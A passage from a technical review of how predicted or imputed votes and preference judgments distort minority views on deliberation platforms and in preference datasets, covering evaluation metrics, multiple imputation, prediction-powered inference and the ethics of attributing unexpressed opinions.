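| US campus protests | Remesh | 309 | 1,020 | 6 | 1.9% |
| Improving Bowling Green, Kentucky | Polis | 2,031 | 896 | 252 | 12% |
| German taxation | Make | 1,050 | 25 | 648 | 62% |

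They compared six kinds of model, some in more than one version:

| Method | How it predicts a missing vote |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Combine the votes of similar raters, or the rater's own votes on statements that attract similar votes |
| Nearest neighbour | Copy the rater's vote on the statement with the most similar text |
| Factorization machine | Multiply a learned vector for the rater by a learned vector for the statement |
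| STUMP | Do the same, but derive the statement's vector from its text |
| SBGCL | Pass information through a network of raters and statements, as CoPL does |
| Language model | Show the model the rater's other votes and ask how they would vote |

For each consultation, the researchers trained the models on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 15%. They excluded passes. The version of STUMP they tested lacks a component that adapts it to the context of each consultation, because only the Remesh data describes that context.

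The metric for individual predictions was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real agreements and the share of real disagreements that the model predicts correctly. A model that always predicts agreement scores 50%, no matter how popular the statements are.

Three other measures describe the group:

- **Approval-rate hit ratio** tests whether the filled matrix preserves the share of people who agree with each statement. The researchers use the real votes to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each statement's approval rate. The hit ratio is the fraction of statements whose approval rate in the filled matrix falls inside that interval.
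- **Consensus distortion** tests whether the right groups hold each view. For each statement, the researchers calculate how far the predicted approval rate is from the real one within each group of raters, such as an age group. They keep the largest of these errors and average it over statements.
- **Community stability** tests whether people who vote alike still do so in the filled matrix. The researchers sort raters with at least ten votes into clusters, first using the real votes and then using the filled matrix. They compare the two sets of clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

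These measures roughly correspond to the three senses of preserving a minority view. The hit ratio covers the first, the view's share. Balanced accuracy covers the second, who holds the view. Consensus distortion covers a weaker version of the second, since it checks groups rather than individuals. Community stability depends on the third, which views go together.

Lequeu and colleagues give an example of why equal accuracy for every group isn't enough. Suppose group A supports one statement and opposes another, while group B does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both statements in both groups is equally accurate for both, but its predictions erase the main disagreement between them.

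### Accuracy was a poor guide

Balanced accuracy was only weakly related to the other measures. It explained 5% of the variation ($R^2$) in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability and, for groups based on political views, 13% in consensus distortion. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but ranked fifth on the hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion.

These percentages pool every model's result on every consultation, and the consultations differ so much that they probably account for some of the variation. Within a single consultation, a more accurate model might also preserve opinion better. Still, SBGCL's rankings show that a model chosen for accuracy alone can do worse on everything else.

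No model did well on all the measures. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that STUMP offers the best compromise, because it was slightly less accurate than SBGCL but caused much less distortion. No model's hit ratio exceeded 0.95 on any consultation. The factorization machine had the lowest average consensus distortion, at 21.7 percentage points, and collaborative filtering had the best average community stability, at 0.229.

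An error of 21.7 points could change which statements officials see. Remesh favours statements with support in every demographic group. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of statement B. B has broader support because at least 30% of each party approves of it. If a model overestimated Republican support for A by 21.7 points, that support would appear to be 31.7%, and A would overtake B.

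Lequeu and colleagues also tested whether more votes per rater would help. In the three consultations with demographic data, they gave the models 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all of each rater's votes. More votes improved balanced accuracy, including for the worst-served group, and reduced consensus distortion. But the hit ratio and community stability hardly changed, so the researchers argue that some failures come from the models rather than from a lack of data.

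### How most-likely filling affects the hit ratio

One likely cause of the low hit ratios is the way the models turn predictions into votes. Every cell of the filled matrix has to hold an agreement or a disagreement. The language model uses most-likely filling, always choosing the more probable of the two, and the models that produce probabilities presumably do the same.

The next table applies this to three of the consultations. It assumes that about 70% of the real votes on a statement are agreements (four out of six for the campus protests) and that the model can't distinguish between raters, so it fills every gap with agreement.

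| Consultation | 95% interval from the real votes | Approval after most-likely filling | Approval after random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| US campus protests | 30–90% | 99% | about 67% |
| Future of Europe | 63–76% | nearly 100% | about 70% |
| German taxation | 66–73% | 81% | about 70% |

Filling each gap with the most likely vote misses all three intervals, including the very wide one for the campus protests. Random draws at the observed rate hit all three without any information about who agrees. Polis's averages would get a perfect hit ratio by construction if the measure allowed fractions of a vote. A model can therefore have a low hit ratio despite having learned something useful about shares, or a high one without any information about individuals.

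Filling each gap with the most likely vote would also explain why more votes per rater didn't help. In the earlier example with two rater types, the share calculated after filling was still wrong even when the model had every rater's type right.

The results for the simpler models fit this explanation too. The nearest-neighbour method did well on the hit ratio and consensus distortion despite its limited accuracy. It copies one real vote instead of choosing the most likely answer, so someone who disagrees with a third of statements will tend to disagree with a similar share of the statements it fills in. Collaborative filtering, which combines many votes before choosing an answer, was much more accurate but did worst on nearly all the measures of distortion and fairness. A direct test would be to fill in the missing votes with random draws from the probabilities that STUMP or the factorization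 machine already produces, then recalculate the same measures.

### How much distortion is sampling noise

Consensus distortion compares predictions with hidden votes, and each group may have few of them. The German taxation data has about 648 votes per statement, of which roughly 97 are in the test set. If four equally large groups cast those test votes, each group has about 24 per statement.

Suppose the true approval rate is 70% in all four groups, and a model has this rate but no information about individuals. The table shows such a model's approximate consensus distortion in percentage points.

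| Test votes per group | Uses the true rate of 70% | Random draws | Most-likely filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 30 | 45 |
| 25 | 13 | 19 | 39 |
| 100 | 7 | 9 | 35 |

With 25 votes per group, even a model that uses exactly the right rate appears to distort opinion by 13 points, because real votes in a small sample rarely split exactly 70 to 30 and consensus distortion counts only the largest of the four errors. Random draws add more noise and raise the figure to 19 points, close to the factorization machine's 21.7. The factorization machine presumably used most-likely filling, so it must have learned something about individuals to score well below 39. Lequeu and colleagues call 21.7 points arguably too high for a democratic process, but much of it could be noise that would disappear with more test votes.

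The problem is worse in the other two consultations in this average, both from Remesh. Their statements have about six votes each, so on average fewer than one vote per statement is in the test set. If a group has only one test vote on a statement, its real approval rate is either 0% or 100%, and the model's error is either 0 or 100 percentage points. Consensus distortion is then little more than an error rate. The researchers average only over statements they consider eligible, which may exclude the worst of these cases.

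The researchers dropped groups with fewer than 25 members and report consensus distortion only for demographic groups. If a rater type makes up 5% of every age group, erasing its view changes each group's approval rate by at most five points, so the measure would barely reflect the loss.

Community stability has a similar problem because the clusters in the real votes may be unreliable. In the French healthcare data, two raters who each voted on ten of the 1,331 statements at random would have an average of 0.08 statements in common. Clusters of such raters could change a lot if the same people had voted on different statements, even without any predictions. Clustering two random halves of the real votes separately would show how much stability to expect. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether 0.229 is a poor result or close to the best possible with such sparse data.

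### Whether the real votes are a fair sample

The hit ratio treats the real votes on a statement as a random sample of what everyone thinks. On Polis, the software influences which votes exist. Small and colleagues give each statement a priority that determines how often raters see it:

$$\text{Priority} = \Big[P_{\text{agree}} \times (1 - P_{\text{pass}}) \times (1 + E) \times \big(1 + 2^{\,3 - N/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

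$P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated shares of raters who agree and who pass. $E$ is larger for statements that help place people on the map, and $N$ is the number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls toward 1 as votes come in.

Because the formula squares the agreement rate, a statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear as one with 40%, all else equal. The recorded votes therefore contain a higher share of agreement than the full matrix would. A model that learns a general tendency to agree from these votes may apply it to unpopular statements that few people have seen.

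Selection can also affect who votes on a particular statement. Raters who vote on only a few statements mostly see high-priority ones, so votes on low-priority statements come disproportionately from people who keep going. Statements submitted late get no votes from people who have already left. If persistent or late raters hold unusual views, the observed approval rate differs from the true one. A model that correctly predicted the missing votes could then produce an estimate outside the confidence interval and get a worse hit ratio than a model that reproduced the bias.

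Leaving out passes also makes the filled matrix differ from the real conversation, because someone who would have passed on a statement gets a definite opinion. The predictions can therefore add disagreement as well as remove it.

The results for the language model are also limited. Lequeu and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, a small model, and only on the three consultations with demographic data, so the test can't show how well the much stronger models that exist would do. They explain that the consultation on the future of Europe alone would require about 250 million predictions. Making that many predictions with a larger model would take much more compute.

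### Selecting statements that represent everyone

Even a perfectly filled matrix can lead to an unrepresentative summary. Halpern and colleagues describe a conversation in which 51% of people support one set of statements and 49% support another. A list of the most popular statements would contain only statements from the first set.

A rule called justified representation prevents this. If $n$ people choose $k$ statements, then in any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of something on the final list. With 1,000 people and a list of five, the rule applies to groups of 200 or more.

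A few predicted votes can determine whether a group reaches that size. Suppose exactly 200 people support a statement that nobody else likes, and a model wrongly predicts that ten of them share the majority's view. The filled matrix then has 190 supporters, so a list with nothing the 200 people support can still satisfy the rule. Errors in 1% of the votes on that statement therefore remove the guarantee for all 200.

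Halpern and colleagues use an algorithm that selects representative statements without predicting missing votes. It starts with a provisional list, shows promising statements to newly arriving raters, and changes the list when the votes suggest that a replacement would improve representation. They prove that with enough raters, this produces a representative list with high probability even if each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements. Choosing in advance which statements everyone will see would require an impractical number of raters. They also considered predicting the missing votes first and then selecting from the completed matrix, but they think this is unlikely to give worst-case guarantees.

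Their experiments still depend on predictions, because testing which statements the algorithm would choose required access to any rater's vote on any statement. They used matrix factorization to fill in the missing votes in 13 Polis datasets. They also removed statements that more than 60% of people approved, since these make representation too easy. They scored each list so that a score of at least 1 guarantees two stronger forms of proportional representation. Their best practical algorithm scored at least 1 in 83% of cases, using 20 votes per person. Choosing the most popular statements scored below 1 in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote in the completed datasets.

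These results show how the algorithm performs on the completed votes, which may contain fewer small groups with distinctive views than the real conversations did. Matrix factorization can erase such groups, as the earlier example of a small block showed. If it did so here, the algorithm had an easier task than it would have in a live conversation. The theoretical guarantee doesn't have this weakness because it assumes real votes.

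Generative Social Choice, a method from 2023, uses predicted ratings to select statements. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them, based on the person's survey answers and some of their earlier ratings. The method then builds a list in which each statement represents a separate group of people. Revel and Pénigaud note that the method comes with a proof of justified representation. But the guarantee can cover only the groups that appear in the predicted ratings. If the language model wrongly predicts that dissenters share the majority's view, the list can meet the requirement according to those predictions and still leave the dissenters out.

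### Voting on behalf of absent people

Filling gaps can also change decisions directly. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) study a group that makes a long series of decisions. Several voting rules help minorities by giving more weight to people who have often lost. But these rules work poorly when people miss votes. If a rule treats an absent person as having approved nothing, it may count every missed round as a loss and give that person too much influence when they return.

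The proposed solution is an artificial delegate, a model that votes on behalf of one person when they are absent. It assumes the person weighs known features of each option, such as cost and feasibility, and approves an option if the weighted total exceeds a personal threshold. It learns the weights and the threshold only from that person's earlier votes. Unlike most of the methods described so far, it doesn't use data from other people, so its design doesn't bias its predictions toward the majority view.

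Shah and colleagues tested delegates in simulated groups of 14 majority and six minority voters, who made 50 decisions, each among five options. They measured each voter's longest run of defeats and how unequally influence was distributed. With delegates, both measures were usually close to their values under full participation, and they stayed fairly stable until people missed more than half of the votes. Under two of the four voting rules, delegates slightly reduced the share of voters who got roughly the representation they were due.

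The test favours the delegates because the simulated voters follow the same kind of formula as the delegates, apart from a little random noise. Real people may care about something that isn't among the recorded features. Majority and minority voters were also equally likely to be absent, so the experiment doesn't cover a minority that stays away because it expects to lose.

The simulation revealed one case in which accurate predictions can hurt a minority. When the most popular option always wins, the minority sometimes benefits because many majority voters are absent. Delegates cast those missing votes and restore the majority's advantage. So even when every filled vote is correct, the voting rule determines whether the minority gains from a complete matrix.

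### Predicting rankings in the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine in 2024. It helps a group agree on a written statement about a political question. Revel and Pénigaud describe how it works:

1. Each person writes their opinion privately.
2. A language model writes several candidate statements for the group.
3. A personalized reward model predicts how much each person would like each candidate. Its training data includes rankings that people gave to statements on other issues.
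4. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs.
5. People rank the top four candidates themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
6. People write responses to the winner, and the process repeats to produce a final statement.

Here the predictions narrow the candidate statements to four, and people make the final choice. If the reward model wrongly predicts that two dissenters would like the majority's favourite, they can correct the error in step 5 by ranking that statement last. But they can't rank a statement that didn't reach the top four. If the model underestimates how much the dissenters would like a statement that both sides could accept, the participants may never see it.

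Correct predictions wouldn't guarantee the dissenters much influence over the choice either. Suppose three people rank a majority statement first, a compromise second and a minority statement last, while two people have the opposite ranking. The majority statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method. Their influence then depends on how well the language model incorporates the dissenters' opinions into the candidate statements and how it uses their responses in the second round.

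Revel and Pénigaud argue against using any of these systems to make binding decisions. They see predicted votes and the statements built from them as a way for people to learn about one another's views and reconsider their own. When the statements are used this way, people who find their view missing can still object, as they can in the Habermas Machine's second round. If the result were binding, an error in predicting someone's vote would become part of the decision.

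## Ways to limit the distortion

Predicted judgments distort results less when the analysis accounts for their uncertainty, when people's real answers correct them, or when researchers use them only to decide which real answers to collect next. These approaches protect against different problems, and only asking a person can replace a wrong prediction of their view with their actual view.

### Filling the matrix several times

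Multiple imputation prevents drawn judgments from making a dataset look more informative than it is. The researcher makes $m$ copies of the matrix, fills each with separate random draws, runs the same analysis on every copy and averages the results. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, give the variance of that average:

$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

$\bar{U}$ is the average variance within the copies, calculated as if every value were real. $B$ is the variance between the copies' estimates.

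In the earlier example, 24 of 100 real judgments favored response 2, and a model added 900 draws. A true rate of 20% or 28% could easily have produced those 24 judgments, so for each copy the researcher first draws a plausible rate and then uses it to draw the other 900 judgments. Suppose five copies give response 2 shares of 21%, 28%, 19%, 25% and 27%, which average 24%. In squared percentage points, the variance within copies is about 1.8 and the variance between them is 15, so $T$ is 1.8 + 1.2 × 15 = 19.8 and the standard error is 4.4 points.

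This is close to the 4.3-point standard error of the 100 real judgments alone, because the draws add no information. But five copies are too few for so many gaps. Rubin's rules widen the 95% interval when $m$ is small, here to about 12 points either side, compared with 8 for the real judgments alone.

Drawing a new rate for each copy is essential. If the researcher used 24% every time, the copies would differ much less and the standard error would typically be below 2 points. Statisticians call the version with a new rate for each copy "proper" imputation. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that repeated draws from a language model aren't proper imputation, because they don't necessarily reflect the full uncertainty about the missing answers. With a low-rank model, a researcher could get closer to proper imputation by refitting the model to a different random sample of raters for each copy.

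The spread of the draws matters too. Before their main comparison, Holtdirk and colleagues tested TabPFN at several temperatures on ten survey questions. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities it predicts. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer, and higher ones even out the probabilities.

| How TabPFN filled the gaps | Median error in the slope | Coverage (target 95%) |
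|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 0.101 | 42% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.056 | 78% |
| Temperature 0.75 | 0.043 | 88% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.049 | 90% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.071 | 66% |

So exaggerating the variety of opinion also distorts the results. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.1, which is near the top of this table.

Multiple imputation preserves the share of raters who hold a minority view if the model's probabilities are right. It also preserves which views occur together if the model draws all of a rater's missing answers together. It can't establish who holds a view, but it shows where the model is unsure. If a rater is assigned response 2 in only two of five filled-in copies of the data, the disagreement between copies shows that the rater's opinion is unknown.

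More copies don't help if the model is biased. When Holtdirk and colleagues repeated their experiment 100 times on two questions, the language model's intervals were wide enough to cover the variation in its estimates, but they missed the correct value because the estimates were biased. The extreme case is a model that doesn't represent one type of rater at all. In the earlier example of 90 raters who approve one set of items and ten who approve another, a model with only one pattern assigns zero probability to the ten approving their own items. Every copy then omits those approvals, so the variance between copies is zero and Rubin's rules give no uncertainty for a wrong answer.

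### Correcting predictions with human judgments

Real judgments can reveal a bias that all the copies share. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) starts with the model's average prediction and adds the average gap between people's answers and the model's predictions on cells that have both. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of raters would choose response 1. On 100 randomly chosen cells, it also predicts 95%, but only 76% of the people chose response 1. The gap is −19 points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about how the model works.

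In this example, the result is just the average of the 100 human judgments, and the model contributed nothing. Predictions are useful only if they are higher for the raters who really are more likely to choose response 1. A later version of the method therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - \lambda f(X_j)\big)$$

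The first sum covers the $N$ cells with predictions only, and the second covers the $n$ cells with a human answer $Y_j$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only human judgments. *PPI++* (2023) sets the weight automatically. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight even if the model is biased, and a suitable weight guarantees that the estimate is no noisier than one based on human judgments alone.

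The gain is modest if the model explains little of the disagreement. In the earlier example with two rater types, predictions based on two past judgments preserved 27% of the variance. Combining 900 of those predictions with 100 real judgments would reduce the standard error from 4.3 to 3.7 points, equivalent to using about 130 real judgments. If the predictions were based on each rater's actual type, the combination would be equivalent to about 160 real judgments.

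Correcting the overall average doesn't correct the average for each group. Suppose the model predicts 95% for everyone, while the true rates are 90% for the 80 raters of type A and 20% for the 20 raters of type B. The corrected overall average is 76%, which is too low for type A and far too high for type B.

| | True share choosing response 1 | Model | One correction for everyone | Separate corrections, on average |
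|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 76% | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Type A | 90% | 95% | 76% | 90% |
| Type B | 20% | 95% | 76% | 20% |

The single correction makes the total exactly right, but the estimate for type B is still off by 56 points, and the estimate for type A is worse than before.

Correcting each group separately requires enough human judgments from each one. With ten independent judgments from type B and a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 10}$, or about 0.13. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 judgments. Ten judgments from one person wouldn't count as ten independent judgments, because they show how consistent that person is rather than how the group divides.

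A noisy correction is far better than a 56-point error. But if type B's true rate were 70%, the overall figure of 76% would be only 6 points off, while an estimate from ten of its own judgments would have a standard error of 14 points. Pooling is then more accurate on average, but it hides whatever is distinctive about the group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes this problem in ordinary prediction tasks, where absorbing small groups into larger ones overwrites their distinct behaviour with the majority's. In its three datasets, most subgroups contained very few people, and non-white people were more concentrated in the smallest ones.

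An intermediate option is to vary how much the estimate relies on predictions. Stratified prediction-powered inference, a 2024 method that *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) uses for comparison, divides the data into strata, which could be rater types, topics or both. It sets a separate $\lambda$ for each stratum, so the predictions count only where they track people's answers. The 2026 paper also applies such corrections to the Bradley-Terry formula. With few human judgments, every method except the one that ignored the predictions occasionally failed to converge.

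The researcher can also choose where to collect human labels. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tests this on a breast cancer diagnosis task with 746 patients, of whom Black patients were the smaller group. The budget covered labels for 10% to 20% of the patients. Choosing patients in proportion to the classifier's uncertainty gave a result about as precise as the same number of human labels alone, so the predictions added almost nothing. The paper's optimized allocation produced substantial gains even though the classifier was poor. Diagnoses have a correct answer, however, so the gains may differ for preferences.

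All of these corrections require the human judgments to be representative of the cells they correct. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to simulated surveys, adds that the model must not have learned from the same judgments. Holtdirk and colleagues cite work showing that the correction remains biased when people's opinions affect whether they answer. In the earlier example, people who would choose response 2 skipped the item two times in three, so correcting with the recorded judgments would give 9.5% instead of 24%. To avoid this bias, the researcher would need to pick cells at random and persuade nearly everyone selected to answer.

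The correction protects estimates of the share of people who hold a view, overall or within a group. It can also protect estimates for combinations of views if the researcher estimates the combination directly, for example the share who chose B on both items, and has data from people who judged both. It doesn't fix individual cells, so anyone who later uses the filled matrix without the correction gets the original errors.

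### Limiting the number and weight of simulated responses

When a new item has no human judgments, the researcher can only limit how much confidence to place in simulated ones. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, do this by choosing how many simulated responses to use. In their illustration, 40% of people would answer "yes", but 60% of simulated responses are "yes". With six responses or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. By about 18, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer contains the true 40%.

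The acceptable number depends on the size of the bias. An ordinary 95% interval centred on 60% excludes the true 40% once there are more than 23 simulated responses. If the truth were 55%, it would take about 370. The researcher doesn't know the bias for a new question, so the method learns from similar questions that people have already answered:

1. For each earlier question, compute confidence intervals from 1, 2, 3 and more simulated responses.
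2. For each number of responses, count how often the interval misses the average of the human answers.
3. Choose the largest number for which this happens on at most 2.5% of the questions, and for which the same is true of every smaller number.

The intervals are meant to miss the true share 5% of the time, but the limit on counted misses is 2.5% because the human average is also uncertain. When an interval misses the true share, the human average is on the opposite side of the true share from the interval only about half of the time, so the count includes only about half of the misses. Huang and colleagues also widen every interval by a constant factor. They interpret the chosen number as the number of people the simulation is worth, and it varied considerably between language models and between subjects.

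*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends this to questions with a few human answers. Its method sets both the number of simulated responses $k$ and the weight $\lambda$ of each one, where a human response has a weight of 1. In the earlier example, 20% of 100 people and 5% of 900 simulated raters dissent. The combined share of dissent is 6.5% when simulated responses have a weight of 1, 12.9% at a weight of 0.1, and 18.8% at 0.01.

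Using 90 simulated raters at full weight would also give 12.9% on average, but 900 at a weight of 0.1 contribute only a tenth as much random variation. So if generating responses costs almost nothing, many lightly weighted ones are better than a few heavily weighted ones with the same total influence. In tests on opinion surveys, Huang and Wang's procedure reached its target coverage with substantially narrower intervals.

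The guarantee holds on average over questions, as both papers acknowledge. If the intervals for 95 out of 100 questions contain the truth, the other five could all be questions about religion. The new question also has to resemble the old ones, so the guarantee offers little protection on a topic that divides people in an unfamiliar way. Both methods are designed to produce a reliable interval for a single figure, usually a share. A researcher could run them separately for each group, but only if the group's members had answered enough earlier questions.

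### Asking the right people

A more direct remedy is to collect real judgments where they would help most. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, choose both the question and the people to ask:

1. A language model estimates how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about everyone's other answers, and the system picks the best one.
2. A neural network that links people to their demographic traits and past answers sorts them into clusters, and the system asks the person at the centre of each.
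3. The network predicts everyone else's answer to the question.
4. The system adds the real and predicted answers to the record and starts another round.

The researchers tested the system on three opinion datasets by predicting people's answers to questions it never asked. On a US election survey, when the system could ask only 10% of people in each round, its relative gain in accuracy over the best competing method was 17% after one round and 13% after four. Using a language model to predict each missing answer separately didn't reliably help, so much of the benefit came from sharing information between people.

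Ding and colleagues also report accuracy for the people whose own answers improve the predictions most. The table shows the results after four rounds.

| People asked per round | Everyone | Most sensitive 10% | Most sensitive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| 30% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Raising the budget from 10% to 50% barely changed overall accuracy, but it raised accuracy by 24 points for the most sensitive 5%. When the system asked few people, its predictions were inaccurate for this group, and this could not be seen in the average.

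Some of this pattern follows from how the group is defined, because it consists of the people for whom real answers made the biggest difference. Accuracy for the more sensitive half of the sample rose from 42.6% to 51.0%. If the same people are in that half at every budget, accuracy for the other half must have fallen from about 55% to 50%. Hearing from more people seems unlikely to have caused that drop, so chance probably helped determine who counted as sensitive. The sensitive group is also not necessarily a minority with shared views.

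The method could overlook a minority in two ways. First, the network starts with only demographic traits as input, so it can't distinguish a rater type that cuts across them. Second, the score for a question adds up the gains over everyone. A question that removes one bit of uncertainty for 5% of people scores 0.05 bits per person, so it ranks below a question that removes 0.1 bits for everyone. A developer could fix the second problem by adding up the gains within each group and choosing the question that helps the worst-served group.

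#### Stopping once the majority is clear

*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to consult as few experts as possible. Its model learns how particular experts' votes relate to one another and to an image classifier's output. For each new image, it simulates the missing votes, requests the expert vote that would be most informative about the consensus, and stops when the estimated chance of getting the consensus wrong falls below a limit.

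On chest X-rays rated by five radiologists, the model predicted every majority correctly from an average of 2.55 votes per image, compared with 3.16 for the better of two alternatives. On colon images rated by three pathologists, the averages were 1.58 and 1.82. A majority of five requires three matching votes, so the model must often have stopped before the outcome was certain. Stopping early is reasonable because the model's estimates of its own error were accurate.

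This rule neglects minorities because their votes don't change the majority label it targets. If the first three of five radiologists call an X-ray normal, nobody asks the other two, so the record contains no dissent even if both would have called it abnormal. The rule also tends to pass over an expert whose votes don't help much in predicting the others', so it collects the least data on the expert whose votes are hardest to predict.

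The same model can be used to predict something other than the majority vote. Kelly and colleagues also tried predicting whether any radiologist would call the image abnormal, which a hospital might want to know for a rare and deadly disease. A single "abnormal" vote then settles the answer, but three "normal" votes are no longer enough. With few queries, the error rate was higher than for predicting the majority, but it fell more steeply with more queries. For preference data, a developer could ask whether any rater type objects to a response, or estimate each type's share to within a few percentage points.

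This would be difficult to scale up. With two possible labels, five experts and one classifier, the model must learn 15 correlations. With PRISM's 1,396 raters and one classifier, it would have to learn nearly a million. Kelly and colleagues suggest a low-rank approximation for larger problems, but that could bring back the risk of losing small groups.

### Marking, withholding and reporting

The dataset can record which judgments came from people, whatever method fills the empty cells. For predicted cells, it can also store the model's probability, so that other researchers can draw their own samples, change the weights or remove the predictions. Without that record, no one can make any of the corrections above later.

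Keeping only the predictions the model is sure of, as SimLabel's confidence threshold does, can be worse than keeping none. Suppose 50 of 100 raters have judged an item, and 24% of them chose response 2. The model predicts the other 50 from two earlier judgments per rater. It is at least 85% sure only about those who chose response 1 both times, about 33 people, and fills their cells with response 1. The share of response 2 drops from 24% to 14% because the cells the model is unsure about stay empty, while all the cells it fills go to the majority response. Random draws for the same 33 people would give 19%. It makes more sense to withhold predictions for a whole topic or group when the model has failed a test on it.

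Giving predicted cells less weight can also disadvantage a minority that has answered fewer questions than other raters. Suppose 20% of raters belong to a minority with real judgments in 10% of its cells, and everyone else has real judgments in half of theirs. If a predicted judgment counts a tenth as much as a real one, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 8%. To correct this, the developer would have to rescale the weights so that each group's share matches its share of raters.

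A researcher can check the effect of filling by reporting results with and without it. Lowmanstone and colleagues did this when they compared prompts containing real labels, filled labels or both. They also found that their three methods produced very different overall patterns from the same dataset. Filling the matrix with more than one method is therefore worthwhile, because a conclusion that depends on the method comes from the model rather than the raters.

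The comparison has to include groups, as the group-level metrics for deliberation platforms do. In the earlier example, all 80 type A raters answered, but only five of the 20 type B raters did. The table shows the share choosing response 2.

| | Human judgments | Without filling | Filled by a model that knows the types | Filled by a model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
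| Type B | 5 | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| All raters | 85 | 14% | 24% | 14% |

The second model leaves the overall share at 14% but lowers type B's support for response 2 from 80% to 31%, which a report of the total alone would not show. The first model is correct, even though it moves the total by ten points. A report should also give the number of human judgments behind each figure, because a figure based on five people has a standard error of about 18 points.

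Comparisons of this kind cannot detect dissenters who never answered. To account for them, researchers have to test different assumptions about the gaps, such as that people who skipped an item were twice as likely to dissent, and report how much the result changes. Holtdirk and colleagues think language models may be better suited to suggesting such assumptions than to producing the main estimate.

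### Opinions that people never gave

Even if the statistics are right, imputation is open to the objection that a filled cell attributes to a real person an opinion they never expressed and often don't hold. In the earlier example of random draws without any history, the overall share was right on average, but about 36 of the 100 raters got a judgment they wouldn't have given.

The objection still applies when predictions are accurate, and accuracy can make it stronger. If someone skipped a question about religion because they feared disapproval, a correct prediction reveals what they chose to keep private. Augmentation doesn't name anyone, but it still presents invented judgments as a group's views.

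Researchers could ask raters in advance for consent to predict their other judgments with a model, and could let them see and correct the predictions. But people who hold unpopular views may be the most likely to refuse. If researchers respect the refusal and leave those ratings blank, the filled data will underrepresent these people, just as it does when dissenters skip items.

Another way to limit the distortion is to disclose which judgments are predictions. In a completed PRISM matrix, more than 99.9% of them would be, so it would be misleading to say that 1,400 people had judged every response. Kelly and colleagues similarly warn that their own method, which can predict what experts would say without asking them, could create misplaced confidence that experts were involved. They add that it isn't directly suitable for high-stakes decisions that require a human. Disclosure works only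 if the label stays attached when others reuse the data, and although it informs readers, it doesn't give raters any say.

The most cautious approach is to keep predictions out of the dataset and use them only to decide what to ask next. The dataset then contains only opinions that raters gave, but the predictions still affect whose opinions those are. If a model wrongly predicts with high confidence that a rater agrees with the majority, the system is unlikely to ask that rater, and the error can go unnoticed. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen raters and items would expose some of these errors. It would also provide the representative sample that prediction-powered correction needs. Judgments collected only where the model was uncertain would need further adjustment to serve that purpose.
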